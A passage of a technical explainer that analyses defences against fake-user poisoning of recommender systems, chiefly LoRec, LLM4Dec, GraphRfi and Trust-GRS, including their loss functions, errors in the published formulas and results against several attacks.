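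$$L = L_F + \lambda_1 L_{ER} + \lambda_2 L_{LLM}$$

L<sub>F</sub> trains the calibrator to classify users, L<sub>ER</sub> is meant to prevent extreme probabilities, and L<sub>LLM</sub> rewards agreement with Llama 2's embedding. The designer chooses λ<sub>1</sub>, the weight on L<sub>ER</sub>, and λ<sub>2</sub>, the weight on L<sub>LLM</sub>. If λ<sub>2</sub> is zero, the language model has no influence.

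### Calling every observed user genuine

The classification loss is:

$$L_F = -\frac{1}{|U_{atk}|}\sum_{u \in U_{atk}} \log p_u \;-\; \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U} \log(1 - p_u)$$

U<sub>atk</sub> is a set of known fake users, U is the set of all users observed on the platform, and the vertical bars give the number of users in each set. The first half is large when known fake users get low probabilities, and the second when observed users get high ones.

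A defender can make known fake users by running a published attack. Zhang and colleagues used the bandwagon attack to make one for every ten observed users, or about 6,150 for a dataset of Amazon video game reviews with 61,521 users. They kept these fake users out of the recommender's training data, where they would have done harm.

A verified list of genuine users is much harder to get, so Zhang and colleagues label every observed user as genuine, including any undiscovered fake users. If the calibrator gives the sticker account a 0.7 probability of being fake, the account adds 1.20 to the loss's sum over observed users, compared with 0.11 for a user at 0.1. Training then lowers the account's score, even though the calibrator had scored it correctly as fake.

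How much harm this does depends on whether the attack is a known one. Imagine a calibrator that can fit any pattern and trains on L<sub>F</sub> alone. Suppose a certain kind of history makes up a share a of the known fakes and a share b of the observed users. The score that minimises the loss for such histories is

$$p = \frac{a}{a+b}$$

If the attacker uses the bandwagon attack with a 1% budget, and all bandwagon fakes share a pattern that no genuine user has, then a is 1 and b is about 0.01. The best score is about 0.99, so the wrong labels have little effect. The known fakes outweigh them because the loss averages over each set separately, which makes each known fake count ten times as much as an observed user.

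If the attacker instead uses a new method whose pattern is absent from the known fakes, a is 0 and the best score is 0. Every example of the new pattern in the training data is labelled genuine, so a calibrator that fits its data perfectly would learn to score the new fake users as genuine. Real networks fit less exactly and give similar scores to similar histories, so they have some chance of catching these users. Still, the labelling compromise does the most harm against new attack methods, which LoRec was designed to detect.

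The same formula shows that p<sub>u</sub> is not the probability that a user is fake. A pattern that is equally common among the known fakes and the observed users gets a score of 0.5. But if the hidden fakes resemble the known ones and make up 1% of the platform, only about 1% of the observed users with that pattern are fake. LoRec therefore can't treat every user who scores above 0.5 as fake, and has to choose its threshold another way.

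Keeping the known fakes out of the recommender's training data may also mislead the calibrator. Recommenders usually predict the histories they were trained on better than other histories. The known fakes could therefore look unpredictable partly because the recommender, which did train on the hidden fakes, never trained on them. A calibrator that learned this difference would do well on the known fakes without getting better at detecting the hidden ones. A simple check is to withhold some ordinary users from the recommender too and see whether their fraud scores rise. Zhang and colleagues tested LoRec with whole components removed, which does not answer this question.

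This separation is at least possible in a sequential recommender, which can process a new history by looking up its items. Many other recommenders learn a separate embedding for each user, so they have none for a user outside the training data. Zhang and colleagues say that extending LoRec to these systems would require a way to model known fakes without letting them affect the recommender.

### The entropy term has the wrong sign

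Since some observed users have the wrong label, it makes sense to stop the calibrator from becoming too sure that they are all genuine. Zhang and colleagues add a term for this purpose, which they call entropy regularisation. Entropy measures uncertainty, and for a yes-or-no judgement it is highest at a probability of 0.5. They print the term as:

$$L_{ER} = \frac{1}{|U|}\sum_{u \in U}\big(\log p_u + \log(1-p_u)\big)$$

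As printed, the term has the opposite of its intended effect. Training minimizes the loss, and this term decreases without limit as a user's probability approaches 0 or 1. A user contributes −1.39 to the sum at a probability of 0.5, −2.41 at 0.1 or 0.9, and −4.62 at 0.01 or 0.99. The term enters the total loss with a plus sign, so its effect is not reversed later. Zhang and colleagues' preprint gives the formula with the same sign, so the error did not arise in preparing the conference version.

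When combined with the classification loss, the effect is worse than a general preference for extremes. Zhang and colleagues set λ<sub>1</sub> to 0.5 and to 1 when they tested other settings. At either value, the printed loss for an observed user always falls as p<sub>u</sub> approaches zero. The table shows how strongly training would push an observed user's score when λ<sub>1</sub> is 0.5. Each figure is the slope of that user's loss with respect to the network's raw output, before a standard sigmoid function turns it into a probability. Training lowers the score if the figure is positive and raises it if the figure is negative.

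| Current score | Without the term | Term as printed | Term with the opposite sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 | −0.30 |
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.50 | −0.48 |

Without the term, the downward pressure on a user's score fades as the score approaches zero. The term as printed keeps that pressure at full strength however low the score gets, so training further lowers the score of an undiscovered fake that already looks fairly innocent. The opposite sign matches the stated purpose, because training then lowers high scores and raises very low ones, and an observed user's score settles at 0.25 when the calibrator has no other information about that user.

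The sign error may be in the published formula but not in the code. Zhang and colleagues report that the term made LoRec's performance steadier and separated the scores of fake and genuine users more clearly, which fits the intended sign better than the printed one. The printed sign gives a loss with no lower limit, which would also tend to make training unstable unless the software caps the logarithms. Only the code that ran the experiments can show which sign they used, and it still needs to be checked. Anyone who rebuilds LoRec from the published formula should reverse the sign.

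Even with the sign reversed, the term is not strictly entropy. It measures how far each score is from 0.5, and its penalty grows without limit near 0 and 1, whereas entropy stays between 0 and 0.69. Both favour scores near 0.5, so this difference matters much less than the sign.

### Agreement with Llama 2

The third loss uses cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their lengths as vectors. It is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they are opposed. In simplified notation:

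$$L_{LLM} = -\,\text{average}_u \; \frac{r_u \cdot l_u}{\|r_u\|\,\|l_u\|}$$

The dot means multiplying the two embeddings entry by entry and adding the results, and the double bars give an embedding's length as a vector. The embeddings must have the same number of entries, so they are first converted to a common size if necessary. The loss falls as the calibrator's summary of a user becomes more like Llama 2's.

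This could help against an unseen attack. Suppose a new attack chooses games that genuine users often buy one after another, so the recommender's signals don't mark their order as unusual, but the games are for machines that few people own together. Some of the known bandwagon fakes have similarly odd combinations, because popular items for different machines ended up in the same history. If Llama 2's embeddings place both groups close together, agreement also pulls the calibrator's summaries of them together. The network h, trained to flag the known fakes, would then tend to flag the new ones. The classification loss works against this because the new fakes are labelled genuine, but there are few of them and each has less weight than a known fake.

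This process can fail in several ways. Llama 2 may be wrong about who is fake, and the loss rewards agreement with it either way. An embedding also contains other information, such as the kinds of games in the history, the length of the list and the wording of the titles. The calibrator could reproduce all of that and learn nothing about fake users. Even if its summary contains Llama 2's judgement, h might not use it, because h learns from the bandwagon fakes which parts of the summary to use.

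High agreement can also tell us little. All the prompts share the same fixed wording, which could make their embeddings point in similar directions. Suppose Llama 2's embedding is (10, 1) for a fake user and (10, −1) for a genuine one. If a calibrator summarised both users as (1, 0), its output would have a cosine similarity of 0.995 with each embedding but would not distinguish the two users. Subtracting the average embedding from every user's embedding before the comparison would reduce this problem.

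Zhang and colleagues found that removing the agreement loss weakened LoRec more against the DP attack, which the calibrator had not seen, than against the bandwagon attack. This suggests that the loss contributes something, and it is what one would expect if general knowledge were reaching the calibrator. But the benefit could come from a better representation of the item text rather than from any knowledge of fraud. Replacing the question about fraud with a neutral request to summarise the purchases would help to distinguish these explanations. If the protection stayed the same, asking about fraud would have added nothing.

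In Zhang and colleagues' main experiments, the recommender builds its item embeddings from text, so the calibrator gets information about item titles from the recommender as well as from Llama 2. They also tested recommenders that learn item embeddings from behaviour alone. With those recommenders, Llama 2 is the calibrator's only source of information about what the items are, so it can add more.

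### LLM4Dec, the version without the recommender

Zhang and colleagues also tested a simpler detector, LLM4Dec, which uses only the language model's embedding:

$$p_u = h(l_u)$$

LLM4Dec omits part of LoRec and also uses l<sub>u</sub> differently. LoRec's calibrator learns to imitate the embedding, while in LLM4Dec h calculates the score from it. If Llama 2's embedding contains a useful sign of fraud, LLM4Dec has direct access to it, whereas LoRec's calibrator has to reconstruct it from item embeddings and predictions. However, LLM4Dec cannot detect whether the sticker was a surprising purchase for this shop's customers.

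In LLM4Dec, h learned from thousands of bandwagon fakes and from observed users with the same imperfect labels, whereas the untuned Llama model in the SemanticShield experiments had no such training. Zhang and colleagues therefore overstate the case when they describe LLM4Dec as depending exclusively on the language model's general knowledge. LLM4Dec tests whether a classifier trained to recognise one kind of fake user from a language model's representations can also detect other kinds.

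LLM4Dec needs nothing from the recommender, so a platform can run it before training and then either delete the suspected fake users or reduce their weights. Zhang and colleagues write in their preprint that p<sub>u</sub> itself can serve as the weight. Taken literally, this would give the most suspicious users the most influence, so they presumably mean a weight that falls as p<sub>u</sub> rises.

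The two designs also differ in how exposed they are to merchants' text. If the seller rewrites the sticker's description, the new text goes into Llama 2's prompt and can directly change LLM4Dec's score. In LoRec, the description affects the agreement loss and, if the recommender encodes item text, the item's embedding. But LoRec's calibrator also receives the recommender's predictions, which depend partly on what other customers bought next.

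## Turning suspicion into training weights

A fraud score protects nobody until it changes how the recommender trains. LoRec, like GraphRfi before it, down-weights suspected users, which also scales their gradients:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_u w_u\,\ell_u(\theta) \qquad \text{so} \qquad \nabla L(\theta) = \sum_u w_u\,\nabla \ell_u(\theta)$$

The gradient ∇ℓ<sub>u</sub> gives the direction and strength of user u's influence on the model's parameters θ. A weight of 0.02 reduces that influence to a fiftieth, so at any point in training, 100 fake users at 0.02 have about as much influence as two at full weight.

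This is exact in a very simple model. Suppose 1,000 customers of the video game shop have bought the same strategy game. The 100 fake customers all bought the vinyl sticker next, and the 900 genuine ones all bought something else. A model whose only parameter is the probability that the sticker comes next would learn a value of 100 in 1,000, or 10%. If each fake user has a weight of 0.02, it would learn 2 in 902, or 0.22%, the same as with two fake users at full weight.

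### Why 100 fake users at 0.02 are not quite two

In a real attack, the fake users' histories differ from one another. Even with very low weights, a hundred of them link the sticker to far more products than two accounts could, and so reach more kinds of genuine customers. The influence of two users can also be enough when there is little genuine evidence. In the bookshop, two accounts put the pamphlet at the top of eight people's lists.

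The effect of a fake user's weight also depends on whether genuine users' losses favor a different parameter value. Suppose a parameter starts at 0 and the fake user's loss is lowest when it is 1. If no other user's loss depends on that parameter, a weight of 0.02 makes it approach 1 fifty times more slowly, but it still reaches 1 with enough training. If genuine users' losses are lowest when it is 0, it settles between 0 and 1, and a smaller weight on the fake user leaves it closer to 0.

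Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, found that ordinary neural networks often behave like the first case. They trained a network to tell cats from dogs on 5,000 photographs of each, and gave one class up to 256 times the weight of the other. The weights strongly affected the network's answers early in training, but after 1,000 passes through the data they had no clear relation to how often it answered "dog". Deleting photographs of one class had a lasting effect. An L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters, restored some of the weights' influence.

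Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, explain the pattern with a simplified network that has enough parameters to fit every label. Loss weights change how soon this network learns each distinction but not the solution it eventually reaches. This suggests that down-weighting works best for a platform when training stops early, and that a long training run could undo some of the effect.

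Both studies are about classifiers, and a recommender under attack probably falls between the two cases. In LoRec's loss, every genuine customer who has not bought the sticker pulls its score down, so the weights should have some lasting effect. A large model might still learn to treat the fake histories separately, in which case they would do little harm. The customers at risk are those whose histories are similar enough to the fake ones that the model treats both alike.

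The training software can also weaken the effect of the weights. *Adam* (2014), which introduced the widely used training method of that name, notes that rescaling the gradient does not change the size of the method's steps. Adam divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its recent size, so a constant factor of 0.02 cancels out. *Unit Scaling* (2023) states that the factor can differ between parameters but must stay constant over time. The cancellation would therefore apply to parameters that only suspected users affect, such as a suspect's own embedding in a system that has one per user. It would not apply in full to the sticker's embedding, because genuine users also affect it.

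### What a false accusation costs

Suppose a platform has 10,000 genuine users and 100 fake ones, and its detector flags 80 of the fake users and 500 of the genuine ones. The table compares removing all flagged users with giving them a weight of 0.1.

| | Pull of fake users | Pull of genuine users |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 100 | 10,000 |
| Removal | 20 | 9,500 |
| Weight of 0.1 | 28 | 9,550 |

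By this measure, the benefit of down-weighting looks modest. It restores the influence of only 50 of the 500 wrongly flagged users, along with that of 8 fake ones. It mainly helps niche products, which removal can erase from the data if the detector flags all their buyers. Choosing between down-weighting and removal makes little difference to genuine users who buy other products.

Unfortunately, a target item is also likely to be an obscure product whose buyers all look suspicious. A weight high enough to preserve a niche product's influence on training also preserves some of the attack's influence, since thirty fake buyers weighted at 0.1 count as much as three genuine buyers at full weight. Down-weighting has a clearer advantage over deletion when the detector's scores change during training, because the system can raise a weight again but cannot learn from a history it has deleted.

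Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust-GRS*, tested simply deleting suspicious data. They used GOAT to attack a recommender trained on Douban data, trained it for five passes, deleted the data with the lowest loss, and retrained it from scratch. They treated low loss as a sign of a fake user, for reasons explained below. The attack weakened as they deleted more data, up to 30%, but the recommender still recommended the target items, and the quality of its recommendations fell by as much as 41%.

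When they deleted 1% of the data, 98% of the deleted data was fake. When they deleted 10%, 65% was fake. If the attack had the study's default size of 5%, these percentages can't refer to users, because the deleted fakes would make up 6.5% of all users, and fewer than 5% of users would have been fake. The percentages may refer to individual interactions, or this test may have used a larger attack. Either way, deleting enough data to catch most of the fake data also removed a lot of genuine data.

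### GraphRfi's joint training

The idea of using a fraud classifier's output directly as a weight is older than LoRec. Zhang, Hung and colleagues (2020), in *GCN-Based User Representation Learning for Unifying Robust Recommendation and Fraudster Detection*, introduced GraphRfi, which trains a recommender and a fraud classifier together. (The lead author is Shijie Zhang of the University of Queensland. Kaike Zhang of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work on LoRec.)

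GraphRfi's recommender is a graph neural network. It treats users and items as points in a network, with ratings as the connections, and builds each point's embedding partly from those of its neighbours. It then predicts how many stars each user would give each item. The classifier receives the user's embedding along with the average squared error of the predictions for that user. The embedding starts from a list of behavioural features, such as the spread of the user's ratings and the number of days between the first and the last. In simplified notation, the joint loss is:

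$$L = \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{(u,v) \in E} g_u\,(\hat r_{uv} - r_{uv})^2 \;+\; \lambda\,L_{\text{fraud}}$$

E is the set of ratings, r<sub>uv</sub> is user u's rating of item v, and r̂<sub>uv</sub> is the predicted rating. The weight g<sub>u</sub> is the classifier's probability that user u is genuine, and L<sub>fraud</sub> is the loss used to train the classifier on labelled users. Suppose the model predicts two stars for a product and a fake user gives it five. The squared error is 9, but if g<sub>u</sub> is 0.1, it adds only 0.9 to the sum.

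A better recommender can make unusual ratings stand out, and a better classifier can keep those ratings from distorting the recommender. But training can also reduce the first term by lowering g<sub>u</sub> instead of improving the prediction. On its own, the first term is lowest when the classifier labels every user as fake, and only the labels in L<sub>fraud</sub> prevent this.

The loophole matters most for people who rate a lot. If the classifier could set each probability freely, the best value for a user correctly labelled genuine would be

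$$g_u = \min\!\left(1,\; \frac{\lambda\,\bar n}{n_u\,\bar\epsilon_u}\right)$$

where n<sub>u</sub> is the user's number of ratings, n̄ is the average number for all users, and ε̄<sub>u</sub> is the user's average squared error. On the Yelp data in the study, n̄ is about nine, and the best results came with λ at 5. A genuine user with nine ratings and an average squared error of 1 would keep full weight. One with 90 ratings and the same error would drop to about 0.5, simply because the larger history contributes more loss. A real classifier has less freedom than this, but the incentive points the same way.

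Zhang, Hung and colleagues tested GraphRfi on Yelp reviews and on Amazon reviews of films and television. In both datasets, 30% of the users were labelled as fraudulent. They trained on genuine ratings first, then added the fraudulent users in steps, measuring the error on held-out genuine ratings. On Yelp, GraphRfi's error was 0.8% lower than that of matrix factorisation, a standard recommender, when the training data had no fraudulent users, and 15.5% lower when it included all of them. GraphRfi's F1 score for detecting fraud was 0.990 on Yelp and 0.976 on Amazon, compared with 0.966 and 0.960 for the best competing method.

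The Amazon detection result deserves less weight than it seems to. The researchers labelled a user genuine if more than 70% of the votes on that user's reviews were "helpful", and fraudulent if fewer than 30% were. The classifier's features include the numbers of helpful and unhelpful votes and their ratio, so a one-line rule could have recovered the labels. The Yelp labels don't have this problem because they came from Yelp's own filter for fake reviews.

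These experiments also used a far larger share of fraudulent users than most later studies assume, and they measured errors in predicted ratings rather than how many people saw a target item. Four years later, *Understanding and Improving Adversarial Collaborative Filtering for Robust Recommendation* measured how often target items were recommended, and adding GraphRfi to matrix factorisation helped only a little. On Yelp data, it reduced the target hit ratio by 9% to 21%, depending on the attack. On check-in data from the location app Gowalla, the ratio fell from 0.201% to 0.174% under the DP attack but rose from 0.120% to 0.154% under a bandwagon attack. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

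### LoRec's running totals

A calibrator score of 0.5 in LoRec does not mean an even chance that a user is fake, so Zhang and colleagues could not simply use 1 − p<sub>u</sub> as the weight. They compare each user's score with the average instead. At each update, LoRec calculates the mean score μ of all observed users and changes a running total ξ<sub>u</sub> for each one:

$$\xi_u \leftarrow \begin{cases} \xi_u - 1 & \text{if } p_u > \mu \\[4pt] \xi_u + \dfrac{A}{B} & \text{if } p_u \le \mu \end{cases} \qquad\qquad w_u = \frac{\sigma(\xi_u)}{\sigma(\xi_0)}$$

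A is the number of users above the mean and B is the number at or below it. The total points lost always equal the total points gained. For example, with ten users and two above the mean, those two lose a point each and the other eight gain a quarter of a point each.

The sigmoid function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e<sup>−x</sup>) turns any total into a number between 0 and 1. Dividing by its value at the starting total ξ<sub>0</sub> gives every user an initial weight of 1. With a starting total of 2, the weight of a user who is never above the mean can rise towards a limit of 1.14, while the weight of a user who is always above the mean falls towards zero. LoRec multiplies the loss on the user's whole history by this weight, so the sticker and the ordinary purchases around it get the same weight.

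The mean is a convenient threshold because it needs no estimate of how many users are fake. It moves with the scores, which shift as the recommender and the calibrator train. Repeated updates also give a wrongly flagged user a chance to recover, which a single decision would not.

### Proposition 4.1 and its reversed signs

Zhang and colleagues support the rule with a short proof (Proposition 4.1). They assume that genuine users' scores are right-skewed, with most scores low and a long tail of high ones, so that the mean exceeds the median. They assume that fake users' scores are normally distributed or left-skewed, so that the mean is no higher than the median. They also assume that fake users have a higher mean score than genuine ones, and that the threshold μ lies between the two means.

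Let α be the share of genuine users above the threshold and β the share of fake users above it. Fewer than half of the genuine users exceed their own mean, and the threshold is higher than that, so α is below 0.5. At least half of the fake users reach their own mean, and the threshold is lower, so β is above 0.5. With γ fake users for every genuine one, the expected changes in the average totals are:

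$$\Delta_{\text{fake}} = \frac{\alpha - \beta}{1 + \gamma - \alpha - \gamma\beta} \qquad\qquad \Delta_{\text{genuine}} = \frac{\gamma(\beta - \alpha)}{1 + \gamma - \alpha - \gamma\beta}$$

Since β is larger than α, the fake users' average total falls and the genuine users' average rises.

The inequalities in the printed proposition are reversed, though the proof is correct. The proposition gives the expected value of the old average minus the new one as positive for genuine users and negative for fake ones, which would mean that genuine users lose weight and fake users gain it. Unlike the sign of the entropy term, this error doesn't affect anyone rebuilding LoRec, because the update rule has the correct signs.

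Suppose that 20% of genuine users and 70% of fake users are above the threshold, with one fake user for every 100 genuine ones. Each user below the threshold gains 0.207/0.803, or 0.258 points. The average change per update is −0.2 + 0.8 × 0.258 = +0.006 for genuine users and −0.7 + 0.3 × 0.258 = −0.623 for fake ones. After ten updates from a starting total of 2, the average total is −4.23 for fake users, which gives a weight of about 0.016, and 2.06 for genuine users, which gives a weight of 1.007.

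The starting total matters a great deal. From a starting total of 10, the same ten updates would leave the fake users' average at 3.77 and the corresponding weight at 0.98, so the defence would have barely begun to reduce their influence.

### The same average, very different weights

Because the sigmoid is curved, the average weight differs from the weight at the average total. A few fake users who escape detection with high totals affect the average weight much more than many whose totals fall from −4 to −8. How many escape depends on whether the calibrator keeps flagging the same accounts. The table shows two extremes for the worked example after ten updates. In the first, each account has an independent 20% or 70% chance of being above the threshold at each update. In the second, the same accounts are above it every time.

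| | Average weight of genuine users | Average weight of fake users | Combined pull of 100 fake users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh chance at every update | 0.92 | 0.06 | 6 |
| Same accounts every time | 0.90 | 0.34 | 34 |

The average totals are identical in both rows and Proposition 4.1 holds for each, but a third of the attack remains in the second row. There, the 30% of fake users whom the calibrator never flags finish with a weight of 1.12, more than they started with.

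Genuine users who always score above the mean do badly too. In the second row, a fifth of them end with a total of −8 and a weight of about 0.0004, which effectively removes them from training. Someone who buys gifts for a large family, or shares an account with three housemates, could plausibly look odd at every update. A user at −8 would need 39 consecutive updates below the threshold to return to the starting total, because the rule subtracts a whole point at a time but adds back only about a quarter.

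This can happen without an attack. Unless every score is the same, at least one user is above the mean, so LoRec flags someone. Zhang and colleagues argue that continued training rearranges the scores between updates, which would move a platform towards the first row. How much this happens depends on the calibrator, and the proof does not cover it.

The rule can also backfire by raising fake users' totals, which happens if they exceed the threshold less often than genuine users. This can occur even when their average score is higher. Suppose the calibrator gives a tenth of the fake users a score of 0.95 and the rest 0.02, while a fifth of the genuine users score 0.15 and the rest 0.02. The fake users' mean is 0.113 and the genuine users' is 0.046, so the calibrator seems to be working. But the threshold is about 0.047, which only 10% of the fake users exceed, compared with 20% of the genuine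 ones. The fake users' average total then rises by 0.124 per update, and after ten updates that average corresponds to a weight of 1.09.

Proposition 4.1 excludes this case by assuming that fake users' scores are not right-skewed. But Zhang and colleagues observe that the distribution of these scores varies with the attack, the settings and the stage of training. The assumption is least safe against a new attack whose pattern is missing from the known fakes, because the calibrator's labels then push most fake users' scores towards zero.

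### Connections that carry no weight

A sequential recommender learns from a fake history only through the loss, so the weight controls the whole of that user's influence on training. A graph-based recommender has a second route. LightGCN, a common example, repeatedly rebuilds each user's embedding from those of the user's items, and each item's embedding from those of its buyers:

$$e_u^{(k+1)} = \sum_{v \in N_u} \frac{1}{\sqrt{|N_u|\,|N_v|}}\; e_v^{(k)}$$

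Here N<sub>u</sub> is the set of items connected to user u, N<sub>v</sub> is the set of users connected to item v, and k counts the rounds of rebuilding. The formula does not include the loss weight w<sub>u</sub>.

Suppose a popular game has the embedding (1, 0), the sticker has (0, 1), and all the sticker's buyers are fake users who also own the game. For simplicity, assume the recommender takes plain averages. Each fake user's embedding becomes (0.5, 0.5). In the next round, the sticker's embedding is built from those buyers and also becomes (0.5, 0.5). For a genuine fan of the game at (1, 0), the sticker's score rises from 0 to 0.5. Setting every fake user's loss weight to zero would change none of these steps.

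Reducing the weight on fake users' losses would still help, because those losses would no longer train the model to rank the sticker highly, and genuine users' losses would push against that ranking. But the sticker's position would still depend on the popular game's. GraphRfi has this problem because it weights the errors in predicted ratings but not the information that passes between neighbours. LoRec avoids it by working with sequential recommenders.

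### Weighting the connections in Trust-GRS

Mu and colleagues' system, Trust-GRS, weights each connection by the user's probability of being genuine, multiplying what the neighbour contributes by that probability. If the fake users in the example have a probability of 0.02, the sticker's embedding shrinks to (0.01, 0.01), and the fan's score for it falls to 0.01. Trust-GRS does not then divide by the total weight, as a normal weighted average would. This matters because all the sticker's neighbours are fake, so the division would cancel the weights and return its embedding to (0.5, 0.5).

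Trust-GRS uses how quickly the recommender learns each user as evidence of whether that user is fake, without a language model or labelled examples. In tests with nine attacks, Mu and colleagues found that average loss fell faster on fake data than on genuine data early in training, probably because fake users resemble one another. GraphRfi assumes nearly the opposite, that fake users are hard to predict. Both can be true because GraphRfi uses errors in predicting star ratings, and an account can rate a product unusually while closely resembling the other accounts in its group.

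After five passes through the data, Trust-GRS takes the 0.5% of users with the lowest loss. It uses PageRank, Google's algorithm for ranking web pages by their links, to find the items that are most connected within this group. It then rescales the items' scores to between 0 (lowest) and 1 (highest) and uses them as fake probabilities. Items outside the group also get 0. Each user's fake probability is the average for that user's items, so the system can also find fake users who were not in the original 0.5%.

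However, averaging can hide a few highly suspicious items among many ordinary ones. A fake user with five target items at 1 and 45 ordinary items at 0 would have a fake probability of only 0.1 and would keep 90% of its influence. Most of the protection then has to come from cutting the target items' connections, which affects everyone connected to those items, including any genuine buyers.

Second, Trust-GRS changes contrastive learning, a technique used in many recent graph-based recommenders. The technique trains the model to give each user similar embeddings in two slightly altered versions of the data, while pushing the embeddings of different users and items apart. Spreading the embeddings out helps new and obscure items, and so also helps target items. Trust-GRS still uses the technique, but it uses the probabilities to push genuine data away from fake data much more strongly than from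 other genuine data.

Mu and colleagues ran 12 attacks on LightGCN with each of three datasets, using five unpopular target items and fake users equal to 5% of the genuine ones. Without a defence, the target hit ratio in the top 50 ranged from 0.04% to 1.3%. With Trust-GRS, it was zero in all 36 tests. They also ran two of the strongest attacks on four recommenders that use contrastive learning, where the hit ratio was between 1.8% and 9.5% without a defence and zero in every case with Trust-GRS.

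Tests of the separate parts show how much the connections matter. These used MovieLens-1M and a contrastive recommender called XSimGCL:

| Defence | Target hit ratio under A-ra | Target hit ratio under CLeaR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7% | 9.0% |
| Weighted connections only | 0.8% | 1.7% |
| Adjusted contrastive learning only | 0.3% | 0.09% |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Trust-GRS reached these zeros only by rounding the item probabilities, turning anything above 0.6 into 1 and everything else into 0. Without rounding, weighted connections on MovieLens-1M reduced the hit ratio under CLeaR only from 0.29% to 0.22%. Rounding at 0.8 reduced it to 0.09%, and rounding at 0.6 reduced it to zero. So against the strongest attacks, the system succeeded by making all-or-nothing decisions about items, which makes mistakes more harmful again. As Mu and colleagues lowered the threshold, recommendation quality fell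 by up to 31% under CLeaR.

The method also depends on the attack being large enough for fake users to make up most of the users with the lowest loss. At a 5% budget, there are many more fake users than places in the 0.5% sample. At 0.1%, fake users could fill at most a fifth of the sample, and the most connected items might well be ordinary bestsellers. The rescaling would still give one of them a fake probability of 1, because the top item always gets that value, even on a platform nobody has attacked. Mu and colleagues report that Trust-GRS has little effect on recommendations from clean data. A bandwagon attack, which was not among the 12 attacks in their study, would be another useful test because its fake users share popular filler items as well as the target.

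## How LoRec performed against unseen attacks

Zhang and colleagues tested LoRec by measuring how many people saw the target items, which the SemanticShield experiments did not measure. They used Amazon reviews of video games (Games, 61,521 users) and of arts and crafts supplies (Arts, 71,364 users), and the news dataset MIND (152,909 users). The average history has fewer than nine items for shoppers and 27 for news readers.

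Each attack added fake users equal to 1% of the genuine ones, or about 615 on Games, 714 on Arts and 1,529 on MIND. It promoted five obscure items whose target hit ratio was zero before the attack. The calibrator's labelled fake users all came from the bandwagon attack. Zhang and colleagues tested LoRec against that attack and three unfamiliar ones: random, DP, and Rev, which uses gradients to work on the attacker's nested optimisation problem. The attackers did not know the recommender's architecture or parameters, and did not plan for a defence. Most tests used SASRec, a sequential recommender built on self-attention, with item embeddings made from text.

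### Exposure of the target items

The table gives the target hit ratio in the top 50 (T-HR@50), in percent. The "best older defence" is whichever of five defences did best in that test. The five were GraphRfi, APR, ADVTrain (another form of adversarial training), StDenoise (which filters out interactions that do not fit the recommender's predictions) and CL4SRec (which uses contrastive learning).

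| Dataset and attack | No defence | GraphRfi | Best older defence | LLM4Dec | LoRec |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games, bandwagon (known) | 0.904 | 0.895 | 0.756 (APR) | 0.235 | 0.105 |
| Games, random | 0.889 | 0.819 | 0.377 (APR) | 0.303 | 0.068 |
| Games, DP | 0.458 | 0.506 | 0.334 (StDenoise) | 0.319 | 0.103 |
| Games, Rev | 0.858 | 0.950 | 0.362 (APR) | 0.432 | 0.080 |
| Arts, bandwagon (known) | 4.078 | 3.542 | 3.542 (GraphRfi) | 0.679 | 0.436 |
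| Arts, random | 5.646 | 5.331 | 3.520 (ADVTrain) | 1.338 | 0.576 |
| Arts, DP | 1.978 | 1.814 | 1.676 (CL4SRec) | 0.790 | 0.440 |
| MIND, bandwagon (known) | 0.259 | 0.206 | 0.206 (GraphRfi) | 0.219 | 0.012 |
| MIND, random | 0.215 | 0.118 | 0.118 (GraphRfi) | 0.044 | 0.005 |
| MIND, DP | 0.099 | 0.123 | 0.082 (APR) | 0.051 | 0.004 |
| Arts and MIND, Rev | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory | out of memory |

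Under the DP attack on Games, each target item reached about 282 people with no defence, 311 with GraphRfi, 196 with LLM4Dec and 63 with LoRec. LoRec had the lowest exposure in all ten tests that ran. Compared with no defence, it reduced exposure under the DP attack by 78% on Games and on Arts, and by 96% on MIND. Under the bandwagon attack, which it had been trained on, the reductions were 88%, 89% and 95%. LoRec was slightly less effective against DP on Games and Arts, but the remaining exposure was almost the same for both attacks because DP caused less exposure when there was no defence.

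When everyone gets 50 recommendations from the 33,243 products in Games, the average product appears on 50/33,243, or 0.15%, of the lists. LoRec kept the target items below that average under all four attacks. On Arts, the average is 0.08%, so a target item at 0.44% still had more than five times the exposure of an average product. On MIND, the average is also 0.08%, and the DP attack raised the target items to only 0.099% without a defense, so the 96% reduction there was from an already low level.

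LLM4Dec, which relies on Llama 2's embedding alone, did better than every older defence in eight of the ten tests. The exceptions were the Rev attack on Games, where APR did better, and the bandwagon attack on MIND, which had supplied LLM4Dec's labelled fakes. LLM4Dec reduced exposure there by only 15%, compared with 80% for the unfamiliar random attack. Bandwagon fakes on MIND read popular articles, as many genuine readers do, so their histories may be hard to tell from ordinary ones with a language model. If so, LLM4Dec's performance may depend less on whether an attack is new than on whether its fake histories contain odd combinations of items.

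### Errors in the printed gains

Zhang and colleagues also print LoRec's percentage gain over the best older defence, excluding LLM4Dec. For T-HR@50 on Arts, these gains do not match the rest of their table:

| LoRec's reduction in T-HR@50 on Arts | Random | Bandwagon | DP |
|---|---|---|---|
| As printed | 42% | 56% | 56% |
| Recomputed against the best older defence | 84% | 88% | 74% |
| Against LLM4Dec | 57% | 36% | 44% |
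| Against no defence | 90% | 89% | 78% |

The printed gains equal 1 minus LoRec's own hit ratio, for example 1 − 0.576 = 0.424, as if the best older defence had always scored 1%. The error understates LoRec's advantage and also affects the average gain for Arts in the text, which should be about 82% rather than 51.63%. The gains for Games and MIND agree with the table.

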